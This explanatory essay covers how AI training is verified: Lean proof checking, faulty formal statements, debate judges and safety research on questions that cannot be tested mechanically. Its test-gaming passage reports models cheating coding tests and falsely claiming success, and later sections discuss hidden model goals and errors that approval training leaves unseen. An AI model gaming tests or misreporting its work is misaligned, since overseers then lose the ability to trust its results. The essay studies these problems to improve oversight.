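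Long proofs are fragile arguments of the kind that judged debate handles poorly. The black-box lower bound on checking them does not apply to a proof checker, because its kernel can go through every step. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude, has 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written kernel accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

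Checking each step also makes long proofs easier to find. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a panel finds each of them once in 200 tries. Getting all ten right in the same try would take about 10²³ tries on average. If the panel knows which steps to aim for and can confirm each one before going on, it needs about 2,000.

Claude agents built a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem out of smaller results in this way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days and used most of them in the final proof. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but Anthropic says the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

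### When an answer passes the wrong test

A proof checker such as Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. If a faulty definition counted only numbers below 100 as prime, Lean would accept a proof that there are finitely many primes. The proof would be valid, but its conclusion would be false as any reader would understand it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore covers what was proved as well as the proof's logic. The communities took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

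If a panel writes the statement to be proved, a shared misconception can enter there and pass every later check. Intermediate statements are less dangerous because a badly chosen one may waste effort but can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof of the goal.

Software tests leave more room for error because they try only some of the possible inputs. A program that is supposed to sort any list could pass five tests by storing the five expected results. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. No program can legitimately pass the tests for an impossible task, so a student trained on the programs that passed would learn only how to cheat.

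Solvable tasks carry the same risk. Suppose one program in 200 solves the problem properly and one in 50 exploits a gap in the tests. Then only a fifth of the passing programs are correct, and training that rewards every pass will at first reinforce the exploit four times as often as the correct solution. As the exploit becomes more common, the correct share of passing programs shrinks further.

A limited check can also mislead the judge of a debate. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a bridge opened before a war, and the judge can look up one fact. The dishonest debater mentions, truthfully, that the architect was born nearby. If the judge confirms this and then trusts the debater more, the check has done harm. The judge might also make the opposite mistake with the honest debater. If that debater says the bridge "opened on schedule in 1931" and the records give the year but don't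 mention a schedule, the judge could take the missing confirmation as a refutation.

An ideal judge would give each result only the weight it deserved, so seeing the result could not make its decisions worse on average. Real judges need to choose relevant facts to check and to distinguish a claim that is false from one that is not recorded.

### Questions without a mechanical check

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Much of what a developer might want a panel to teach can't be definitely tested.

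Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, which people can tell even if they can't explain how. Fuzzy tasks are difficult when human judgment is also systematically flawed, as it is in deciding what a body of research implies.

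Their main concern is a plan to have AI agents do research meant to make more advanced AI safe. The agents and their human colleagues would have to estimate how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A developer can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm. Researchers must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and no program can check their judgment of how strongly that evidence bears on the question.

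They must also combine pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose three safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if half of each test's failures come from one assumption that all three share, all three miss it at least 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared failures to be more common in AI research than in human research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods.

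Training on human approval can also leave a model with only the errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 80 of a model's 100 errors and training removes those 80, the work looks flawless to them even though 20 errors remain.

In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes, as they did with the aether. Physicists could be wrong for decades without causing a disaster. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone discovered the error.

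Most questions can be checked at least in part. For example, a developer can mechanically verify the dates, quotations and arithmetic in an essay on the causes of a war. This removes some of a panel's shared errors from the training signal, but the panel still has to judge the interpretation.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main options for the part that remains. One is to break the task into pieces that a person can judge, as debate does, though they argue that existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The other is to train models on tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on the skill carrying over to the rest. Developers would then have to predict whether it had, because they have no direct way to measure it on the tasks that matter most.
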